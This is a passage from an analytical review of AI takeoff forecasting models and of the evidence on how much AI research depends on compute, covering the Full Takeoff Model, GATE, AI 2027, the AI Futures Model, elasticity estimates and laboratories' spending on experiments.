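The model's inputs are also three years old. Davidson assumed that algorithms for training advanced AI doubled in efficiency every 2.5 years, and said that a faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years. Cunningham and colleagues cite a threefold annual gain, which is a doubling about every eight months. On their figures, effective compute has recently grown twelve- to fifteenfold a year, and at that rate four orders of magnitude would take less than four years. The model is now more useful for showing how its parts interact than for its dates.

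### Progress after full automation, with chips held fixed

Spending and chips grow throughout the Full Takeoff Model, so it can't isolate the effect of software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, removes both sources of growth. Its model starts when AI has fully automated AI research, defined as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast. Computing power then stays constant, and better software supplies more research labour.

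The simulation needs four inputs, which it draws at random:

- how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over, from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8;
- the returns to software research (r), from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2;
- how far software can improve before it reaches a ceiling, from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude;
- how much a doubling of parallel research labour speeds up progress, where the median makes it about 1.23 times as fast.

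With the median values, software goes from doubling every three months to doubling every 11 days. Each of the next few doublings takes about 3% less time than the one before. But r falls steadily as software approaches its ceiling, and about a sixth of the way there it drops below 1 and progress starts to slow. In this case, most of the change comes from the initial jump, and the later acceleration is mild and temporary.

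Forethought reports its results in years of recent AI progress, counting gains from both software and hardware.

| Amount of progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

The note rounds the one-year figures to 60% and 20%, and warns against trusting more than one significant digit. It assumes that software has supplied half of recent progress, so fitting three years of total progress into one would require software to improve six times as fast as it has recently. Fitting ten years into one would require it to improve 20 times as fast.

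The range for the initial speed-up nearly determines these results by itself. If software kept its initial pace for a year and never came near the ceiling, it would have a 60% chance of averaging at least six times the recent pace and a 17% chance of averaging at least 20 times, close to the published numbers. The four-month results depend much more on acceleration. Three years of progress in four months requires 18 times the recent pace, and only 21% of the initial speed-ups are that high, which is about half the published chance. Ten years in four months would require 60 times the recent pace, which is outside the range, so the 12% chance comes entirely from runs that speed up later.

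The evidence for the initial speed-up is therefore crucial, but there is little of it. Five AI researchers guessed that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. Their average guess implies about 10 times for software, while their separate estimates for each source of improvement imply 28. A simple economic model gives 15. The note uses a lower median of 8, partly because less capable AI will already have made the easier improvements by then. It also assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between research labour and experimental compute. If the two are gross complements, 900 times as much labour would have much less effect.

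The value of r involves just as much judgement. The note starts from the same estimate for computer vision as Forethought's earlier analysis, 1.4, and makes similar adjustments, which raise it to about 4 and then lower it to 1.2. Without the upward adjustments, r would be well below 1.

Forethought got similar headline results in a version where companies must retrain their models and in another where AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. Ten years of progress in one year is therefore possible in this framework but unlikely, and even three years of progress in one would leave most businesses little time to respond. The simulation doesn't model the economy, so it can't show whether growth had already risen before the simulated period began.

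### Automation, output and investment in one loop

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, goes furthest in the other direction. Its three parts form a circle:

1. Investment in chips, factories and research increases effective compute.
2. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them.
3. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output becomes new investment.

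The second step works in two ways. More compute for training widens the range of tasks that AI can do, while more compute for running AI increases the amount of work it does on each task. A larger economy can pay for more of both. In an outside review, Golub says the model's main contribution is to combine compute, automation and growth with investment that responds to them. Companies in this economy can increase the total supply of labour by buying chips.

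The model sets investment as if a single planner managed the whole economy to maximise the value of everyone's present and future consumption. By default, the planner foresees exactly how useful AI will become, so it spends heavily on chips before they have raised output, and AI companies never have to convince hesitant investors. With the default settings, according to Epoch AI, the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development.

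That is far from what happens in the real economy, and Epoch AI considers the resulting default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Users can switch on three additions that make the model's forecasts more conservative. In one, developers invest less because other firms capture part of the benefit of their research. In another, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to automate and revise their beliefs as they see results. The third makes it harder for displaced workers to move into jobs that AI can't do.

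Other simplifications bias the model's growth estimates both upward and downward. The model makes automation too easy by letting AI do physical work without robots. But it also leaves out productivity gains from sources other than AI, so an AI that discovered a better material or medicine would add nothing extra to growth. Building new chips and factories quickly costs more than building them slowly, and these adjustment costs prevent the economy from expanding all at once.

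In GATE, output rises as AI takes over tasks, long before it can do them all, and the extra output funds further automation. This is the combination of new hardware and early economic impact. However, GATE doesn't show that this combination is more likely than the others, because it assumes every link in this feedback loop. Users can learn from it how the strength of each link affects the result. For instance, if AI substitutes less well for human work, automation adds less output, and there is less reason to build more data centres. Epoch AI itself recommends treating the results as a qualitative picture of how these forces interact.

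### Forecasts based on research speed-up

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, has a separate *Takeoff Forecast* that doesn't model the economy or require new chips. The forecast starts with a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the job of the best human programmer at an AI company, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. It then estimates how long people would need to reach the next milestone without help from AI, and divides that time by how much AI speeds up the work.

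For example, the forecast gives a 15% chance that a superhuman coder is already as good as the best human AI researcher at everything else in the job. Otherwise, it estimates that people would need a median of four years to close the gap. A superhuman coder would make algorithms improve five times as fast, so even without further speed-up the four years would shrink to under ten months. The forecast repeats the calculation for later milestones, where AI helps more. In AI 2027, superhuman coding arrives in 2027 and general superintelligence about a year later.

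The forecast gets its short takeoff by dividing several years of human work by large multipliers, and both the years and the multipliers are judgements. It also assumes a software-only path, since training compute doesn't increase. Forethought's simulation relies more on estimates of r, and gives about a 20% chance of even faster progress than AI 2027's median.

#### From separate forecasts to a single model

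In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its separate forecasts with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model has two main milestones. The first is an "automated coder", reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The second is AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier forecasts did, largely because it predicts a smaller speed-up from AI that can do only part of the work.

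Newer evidence has brought the dates forward again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that the length of tasks AI could do seemed to be doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5.

Dates forecast from task length are sensitive to two judgments. Forecasters must decide what length corresponds to an automated coder, and Kokotajlo cut his own answer from three years of human work to one after trying a newer model. They must also decide whether task length will keep doubling faster. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and that changing the one for this second assumption could move the automated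 coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters. Its headline forecast of 99% automation of AI research in about 2032 falls between those dates, though being simpler doesn't necessarily make the model more accurate.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two more ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. It prefers the one based on how much AI already speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI now makes them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

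This estimate is sensitive to how much AI helps today. A METR study measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought the true figure was higher because people who expected to benefit from AI were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 would delay the result by about a year. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold speed-up. If the gain doubled every 3.6 months, as Anthropic's surveys suggest, keeping Kokotajlo's other figures would move the date to late 2027.

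#### Revenue as an anchor for capability

In the other new method, the modelers relate the leading AI developer's annual revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the score is now rising by about 15 points a year. The modelers then guess how much the leading developer would be earning when it first has an automated coder, and find the capability and date that correspond to this revenue.

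Linking revenue to capability rather than to the calendar has the advantage that revenue in the model would grow more slowly if slower construction of data centres held back capability. But the method leaves out profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers, which also affect revenue. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but the authors expect this growth to slow, so their median estimates of current growth are five- to sevenfold a year.

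Even that pace would soon affect the wider economy. A company that earned $50 billion a year and grew sixfold annually would earn $1.8 trillion after two years, about 1.5% of current world output. If an automated coder arrived on such a path, some economic effect would probably come before full automation of AI research.

Higher capability produces revenue in the model, but that revenue doesn't fund more chips. Growth in chips comes from a separate projection. The method therefore assumes that customers will pay for more capable AI as it appears, and we can't use it to learn whether a takeoff could happen without paying customers.

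Estimates based on task length, programmers' speed-up and revenue all give similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the three methods aren't fully independent, because the same people chose the inputs for all of them and each uses the same projection of effective compute to turn a level of capability into a date. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but accept that they may still have favoured their existing views.

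They also compare events with *AI 2027* and find that progress has been about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. But the early pace doesn't confirm the takeoff forecast, because takeoff depends on what happens after AI has taken over far more of the research.

#### What shapes takeoff in the newer model

The August update also made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. It simulates each training run, whereas the previous version let a company benefit from new algorithms without first training a new model with them. Training time is the delay that Ord emphasises, and including it mainly makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

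Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast different takeoffs after coding is automated, mainly because they disagree about how fast AI's research taste will improve, according to a comment by the AI Futures Project on its blog. Research taste is the ability to choose promising experiments. Better taste lets a company learn more from the same number of experiments, so it partly makes up for a shortage of experimental compute.

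The model also leaves out AI's contribution to chip design and production. Brendan Halstead, the update's third author, thinks including it would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely, and Lifland also shortens his forecast to account for AI in hardware and the general economy. The project's forecasts rely mainly on software, but chips and the economy would help complete a takeoff if software alone were not enough. All the forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without delays caused by governments or by companies' own caution.

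### What happens if compute grows more slowly

AI companies may not be able to keep increasing their computing power at the recent rate until 2030. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a slowdown would delay AI progress, which they track with METR's measure of task length.

In their model, task length depends on the effective compute used in training. Algorithms improve according to the same law of motion as before, except that experimental compute is the only input to research, so algorithmic efficiency eventually grows r times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, effective compute then grows at (1 + r) × g, and the growth rate of task length is proportional to that. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of task length.

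This assumption rules out software-only acceleration, because extra researchers, human or artificial, have no effect. The proportional relationship doesn't depend entirely on it. If AI did all the research and r was below 1, efficiency would still eventually grow in proportion to the stock of chips, but with the larger multiplier r/(1 − r). The forecast fails if r is 1 or more, because progress could then continue at a steady or rising rate without more chips.

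Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model by comparing different sizes of language model within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in one family use much the same algorithms. Larger training runs extended task length at a similar proportional rate in every comparison, and a single rate explained about 91% of the remaining variation. The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. These results support the link from training compute to task length, but they don't test whether experimental compute alone drives better algorithms.

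One forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending, under which growth in compute slows from about 2028. It predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if past trends continue. The 2029 date matches a simple extrapolation in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which started from tasks of 39 minutes and assumed that this length doubles every 218 days.

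AI that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than if the past trend continued. The delay is longer because this milestone is further away, so more of the doublings needed to reach it happen after compute growth slows. If a milestone needs eight doublings at seven months each, and the growth rate halves after the fifth, the last three take 42 months instead of 21. A milestone that needs only five doublings would not be delayed.

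A slowdown in compute would thus lengthen the later stages of takeoff most. It would matter less if AI sped up research at the same time. In its paper, METR expects limits on compute to slow progress somewhat, but it also expects AI to substantially automate AI research once it can do tasks that take people tens of hours. That would shorten the time until AI can do month-long tasks.

Recent data also weaken the assumption of a constant trend. Whitfill and colleagues fitted their model to a doubling time of seven months, but the AI Futures Project's 2026 estimates are 4 to 4.5 months. If growth in computing power didn't speed up by a similar proportion, something else must have contributed. Even if it did, we can't tell from two steady trends which caused the other, so the model's causal link comes from its equations.

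### Which links are results and which are assumptions

The clearest result is that an easier path to full automation tends to bring both an earlier date and a faster takeoff, although Davidson's choice of correlated inputs strengthens this pattern. His model also shows why the reverse can happen when only the gap changes. Whitfill and colleagues forecast longer delays for more distant milestones, but this result comes from their assumption of a proportional link between compute and capability.

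The links between capability and the economy are mostly assumptions. The equations in the Full Takeoff Model and GATE make output rise with automation, and neither model has a realistic delay between an AI being able to do a job and a business giving it that job. The AI Futures Project fits its link between capability and revenue to past data but assumes that a similar relationship will continue.

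None of these simulations properly tests whether a fast, software-only takeoff comes before the economy reacts. They either hold chips fixed and leave out the economy, or include the economy and let chips grow. The six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues in the previous section comes closer, but it takes AI's small share of ordinary work as an input. A proper test would combine a software loop with separate estimates of how fast businesses adopt AI, and allow either process to finish first.

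| Model | Stock of chips | World output | Time between milestones | When output rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (Davidson) | Grows | Modelled | Median of about 3 years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Years before AI can do all cognitive tasks, with no delay in deployment |
| Fixed-chip simulation (Forethought) | Fixed | Not modelled | About a 60% chance of 3 years' progress in one year, after full automation of AI research | No forecast |
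| *GATE* | Grows with investment | Modelled | Depends on the user's settings | As AI takes over tasks, after investment has risen |
| Takeoff forecast (AI 2027) | No increase in training compute | Not modelled | About 1 year from superhuman coder to superintelligence | No forecast |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026 (AI Futures Project) | Follows a separate projection | Only the leading developer's revenue | Varies by forecaster, with very fast takeoffs less likely than before | Revenue rises with capability, but there is no forecast for GDP |
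| Compute slowdown (Whitfill and colleagues) | Grows more slowly from about 2028 | Not modelled | Month-long tasks at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029 | No forecast |

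## Estimates of how much AI research depends on compute

The simulations of a software-only takeoff all rely on a guess about how far extra researchers can compensate for a fixed supply of chips. The less they can compensate, the more the acceleration depends on new hardware. Several groups have tried to replace the guess with measurements, using laboratories' hiring and spending, training experiments, and reports of how much AI speeds up research.

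### Labour and compute at four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu start from the formula in which research output depends on experimental compute and labour, with an elasticity of substitution σ between them. They then suppose that AI can replace human researchers and that the stock of chips is fixed. Whether progress accelerates depends on both σ and the returns to software research (r):

- If σ is above 1, labour can stand in for compute, and progress accelerates if r is above 1.
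- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed 1. With a weight of one-third, r would have to be above 3.
- If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute caps research effort. Progress then accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

The estimate of σ uses 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers come from a business database, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. Wages come from financial statements where these exist, and otherwise from sources such as job adverts and salary websites.

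The method relies on companies trying to keep costs down. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company buys more compute per researcher, and the size of its response reveals σ:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant,

where K is research compute, L is the number of researchers, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The estimate is 2.58, far above 1. At that value, a halving of the relative price of compute goes with a sixfold rise in compute per researcher.

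But this version does not account for model size, and researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which replaces total research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its frontier models. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

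The same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose that the price of compute halves relative to wages, while an AI company's compute per researcher and the size of a frontier training run both grow sixfold. If we count total compute, the company bought far more when the price fell, so it seems able to use compute in place of labour. But the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose, because each one takes six times as much compute at half the price and so costs three times as much relative to wages. The company still pays for as many of these experiments per researcher as before, which suggests that it can't replace them with labour.

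Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods.

| Sample or method | σ with total compute | σ with frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Only price differences that local wages explain | 2.77 | 0.13 |

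They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is true of the frontier version, whose estimate is always near or below zero. The total-compute version is less stable, and its estimate drops just below the threshold of 1 when prices are calculated differently.

Neither version is clearly right. The total-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should have made no difference, and it changed the answer completely. The frontier version depends on a crude assumption about research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumption also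 puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the frontier version's close fit to the data is little evidence for it.

If the frontier estimate is right, software alone could speed up progress only temporarily, and lasting acceleration would need new hardware. Better algorithms might not remove this limit. They could let the same chips run both more experiments and more AI researchers, and if both doubled, research effort would double whatever the value of σ. But a company would also use those algorithms to train a better frontier model, and the frontier estimate assumes that the experiments that matter grow with that model.

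AI researchers could get around this by learning to predict large-scale results from ever smaller experiments, though these may reveal little about what works at much larger scales. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed and say more data is needed to settle the question.

A value of σ below 1 doesn't rule out a fast takeoff either. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a σ of about 0.83. Even unlimited superintelligent researchers could then speed up software progress only about 30-fold, but that would still fit decades of progress at today's pace into about a year. With equal weights on labour and compute, the ceiling is about 300-fold if σ is 0.89 and only twofold if σ is 0.5. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on how far σ is below 1, and estimates of σ range too widely, from below zero to 2.8, to determine that.

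### What laboratories spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and $1.8 billion on running models for users. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models.

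The estimate has a wide margin of error. It relies on documents that OpenAI showed to investors before the year was over, and Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of each training run. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. These ranges give a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the highest figure is less than a quarter of the research budget, so the main finding doesn't depend on the exact cost.

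Final training runs also took a minority of R&D compute spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, which published their research spending when they went public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. Chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments make up a smaller share of computation than of spending.

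These figures also show how uncertain Whitfill and Wu's data are. They assumed that research used a third as much compute as training, whereas Epoch AI's estimate implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on final training runs. Much of the difference may come from how "training" and "research" are defined, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how its accounts separate them. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimates of σ if it were the same factor every year, but both estimates could be wrong if the true ratio changed as the companies grew.

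Spending shares are useful in growth models because, for a company that minimizes its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises with 1% more of that input. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of AI research spending at 59% to 75%, with a central estimate of two-thirds. If σ is 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, each 1% increase in the supply of AI researchers then raises research output by only about a third of 1%.

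This makes a software-only acceleration less likely. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three fields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Multiplying the estimates by one-third lowers them to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress then fades. Tadepalli found acceleration in 49% of draws, but that model leaves out experimental compute, so a similar reduction would count against the result.

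However, the estimates of r might be too low. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by the staff and compute of AI companies, which leaves out universities, where staff and compute probably grow more slowly. With universities included, the same progress would have come from less growth in effort, which implies higher returns.

Spending shares describe how much each input matters today, when researchers are scarce and expensive. We can't use them to predict what would happen if AI made research labour a thousand times more abundant, because that depends on σ. But they show that the leading companies currently make progress using very large amounts of experimental compute, and recent spending suggests that these companies want more. OpenAI's compute spending on research and development was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute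 than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. For 2026, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Much of this compute will serve customers, so the total doesn't measure how much research needs.

### Algorithms that work best at large scale

Hardware could also hold back software progress even if researchers could run all the experiments they wanted. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms for pretraining language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small language model and measured how much extra compute it then needed to perform as well as before. Most innovations saved less than half the compute.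 Together, the innovations they tested improved efficiency 7.9-fold, and adding published estimates for others brought the total to less than 100-fold.

The missing gains seem to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes using the transformer, which underlies today's language models, and the LSTM, the leading design before it. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending these trends to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for 88% of that gain, measured in logarithms.

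Both changes bring larger gains in larger training runs. A company that used the same transformer in ever larger runs would therefore seem to make steady algorithmic progress compared with an LSTM, even if nobody invented anything new. If its stock of chips stopped growing, this source of progress would stop too. For a very small run of 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold over the whole period, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that ten years of Moore's law would bring. They add that an algorithm with large benefits at scale may look unremarkable in a small test, so a shortage of compute would make such algorithms harder to discover as well as less useful.

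This makes r harder to measure. A recent type of transformer, called a mixture of experts, divides its work among specialised parts. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year as training runs grow. But it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so its yearly improvement relative to that design is zero. An estimate of r based on progress relative to an old design may therefore include gains that AI researchers couldn't reproduce on a fixed stock of chips.

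The evidence for this is strongest at small scales, since the models had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues extended their trends to a 2023 compute budget about a million times that of the smallest training runs in those trends, even though the budget follows the growth of notable models in general rather than of the top performers. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total when the measured difference in scaling was raised or lowered by 25%. But better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap, and the study stops in 2023, so it omits most of the recent progress from reinforcement learning.

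Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress has favoured large runs, but suggest that companies may have found such algorithms because they were looking for them. Compute budgets were growing every year, so companies had little reason to look for better ways to use small ones. They also had no reason to look for algorithms that need more chips than anyone has, which nobody could have tested. If the stock of chips stopped growing, human or AI researchers might concentrate on getting more out of it, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call such a change of direction "directed technical change".

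This reply shows that progress needn't stall on fixed hardware, but there is little evidence of how fast it would be. Cunningham and colleagues summarize Gundlach and colleagues as finding that efficiency has improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The small-scale rate may understate what a determined effort could achieve, because the best-funded teams were working on something else at the time. It may also overstate what is possible without much compute, because people working at small scale could adapt ideas first discovered with large amounts of it.

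### How strong the feedback is today

Cunningham and colleagues measure the whole feedback loop at once, so they don't need to know σ. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends on the product of three quantities, and they measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

1. The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year.
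2. Capability responds to efficiency with an elasticity of 6.5. In practice, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the index.
3. The response of research effort to capability is unknown, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The answer is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each point on the index.

At that threshold, each gain in capability is just enough to produce the next one. An extra point raises research effort by 15%, which eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, and this adds another point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

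Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies from that time didn't establish that AI sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have compounded to more than ninefold. At 9%, each extra point leads to only about 0.6 of a further point, so each round of gains is smaller than the last.

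#### Why the fourfold figure is probably too high

The fourfold gain is the staff's own assessment, and technical workers in a 2026 METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The fourfold figure also describes the effect on human tasks, which are only part of research. If labour has a weight of one-third and σ is 1, making researchers four times as productive raises research output only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. This calculation therefore includes the shortage of compute too, and a lower σ would make the gain smaller. The per-point figure also combines two models, because staff were reporting on Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from Opus 4.8's score.

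#### Why the return may be rising

An average over 16 points can understate recent gains. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight points had raised productivity by only 30% in total, a fourfold overall gain would mean that the last eight had roughly tripled it. That is 15% per point, which is already at the threshold. With a twofold overall gain, the last eight points would have added only about 5.5% each.

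The other inputs are also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the result changes considerably depending on which one is used. The table holds the growth of research effort fixed at threefold a year and the gain in productivity at 9% per point.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Further points from each extra point |
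|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small runs | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, frontier runs | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining, the value in the calibration | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3.5-fold | All algorithms | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | All algorithms | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Only the highest estimate puts the loop above the threshold, and even that estimate no longer does if AI has made staff twice as productive instead of four times. If progress depends on ever larger training runs, the lowest estimate is the most relevant to a world with fixed hardware. The calibration therefore supports the conclusion that AI research isn't yet accelerating by its own power, but the margin is uncertain. The paper calls it a rough, back-of-the-envelope calculation.

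A METR experiment gives more direct evidence of what a company gains by spending more on automated researchers. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human researchers' improvements cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and the returns to spending on them fell much more slowly. This suggests that running more copies of today's agents adds little after they have found the easy improvements. However, the agents' results come from a single run on one task, and newer models may get further.

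### What AI companies report about automated research

AI companies describe a much larger change than the calibration alone suggests, but most of their figures measure something other than research productivity. By Anthropic's count, which Chan and colleagues cite, AI did 26% of the company's research and development work with only broad human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. OpenAI and Google say they use AI in nearly all their technical work. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer adds per day grew about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

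These measures can't simply replace the fourfold figure. If AI took over 26% of researchers' existing work and they spent the saved time on the rest, they would get through about 35% more work. The actual gain could be larger because AI also helps with work that people still lead, or smaller if part of the 26% is work that nobody would have done without AI. Lines of code are an even less reliable guide, since a long program can contribute less to research than a short one.

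Anthropic's test of research decisions is more relevant to the compute question, because better research taste can partly make up for a shortage of compute for experiments. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

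How AI companies divide their chips may be better evidence of how much research depends on compute than what they say about it. OpenAI said that the share of its research compute devoted to its coding AIs grew 100-fold in six months, so the share was at most 1% beforehand. OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments, so it presumably expected AI labour to be at least as valuable. This suggests that AI labour and experiments can replace each other to some extent, but it doesn't show how far the shift could go before a lack of experiments made further AI labour useless.

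Outsiders have checked hardly any of these figures. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its research AI carried out. Companies choose what to publish, and Chan and colleagues describe the reporting as incomplete and uneven. Their own paper isn't fully independent of the companies, since Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are co-authors. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from AI haven't yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

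### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of existing data will achieve little and that researchers should run experiments instead. One experiment would give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each team improves an algorithm. If teams with little compute did almost as well as teams with more, software progress could probably continue without new chips. Another would test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones, the question on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ.

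Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both labour and compute, using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone gave nearly as much as doubling both, compute would not be much of a bottleneck at present. The managers would be guessing, but they know more about their own laboratories than outsiders can infer from rental prices and job adverts.

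The most informative experiments would test whether an algorithm still works at the frontier, but they require frontier training runs, which only a few companies can afford. Those companies also hold spending records that outside researchers lack. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring them to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and automated researchers. No public data exist on spending on automated researchers, the part that would grow most in a software-only takeoff.

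## How capability reaches revenue, productivity and GDP

For AI to affect the economy, companies have to buy it, fit it into their work, and turn the time it saves into goods and services that people want. Each step takes time and can reduce the gain. AI's effect therefore looks larger or smaller depending on the step at which one measures it.

### From capability to growth figures

Capability has grown faster than revenue, productivity or GDP. The AI Futures Project's latest doubling times imply that the length of software tasks AI can do grows six- to eightfold a year. AI's value may grow faster or slower than that, because a system that can do eight-hour tasks may be worth more or less than eight times as much as one that can do one-hour tasks.

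Revenue has mostly grown more slowly, but still extremely fast, at rates from around threefold a year at AI companies in general to tenfold a year at Anthropic. Some dollar totals in the press come from unnamed sources, so growth over several years is more reliable than any single total. Revenue also doesn't measure how much customers benefit, since they may gain much more from AI than they pay for it, or they may be paying for trials that produce nothing useful.

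Spending on chips has grown about as fast as revenue. Much of this money goes to renting chips from other companies, which use it to finance new data centres.

#### Investment as an early economic effect

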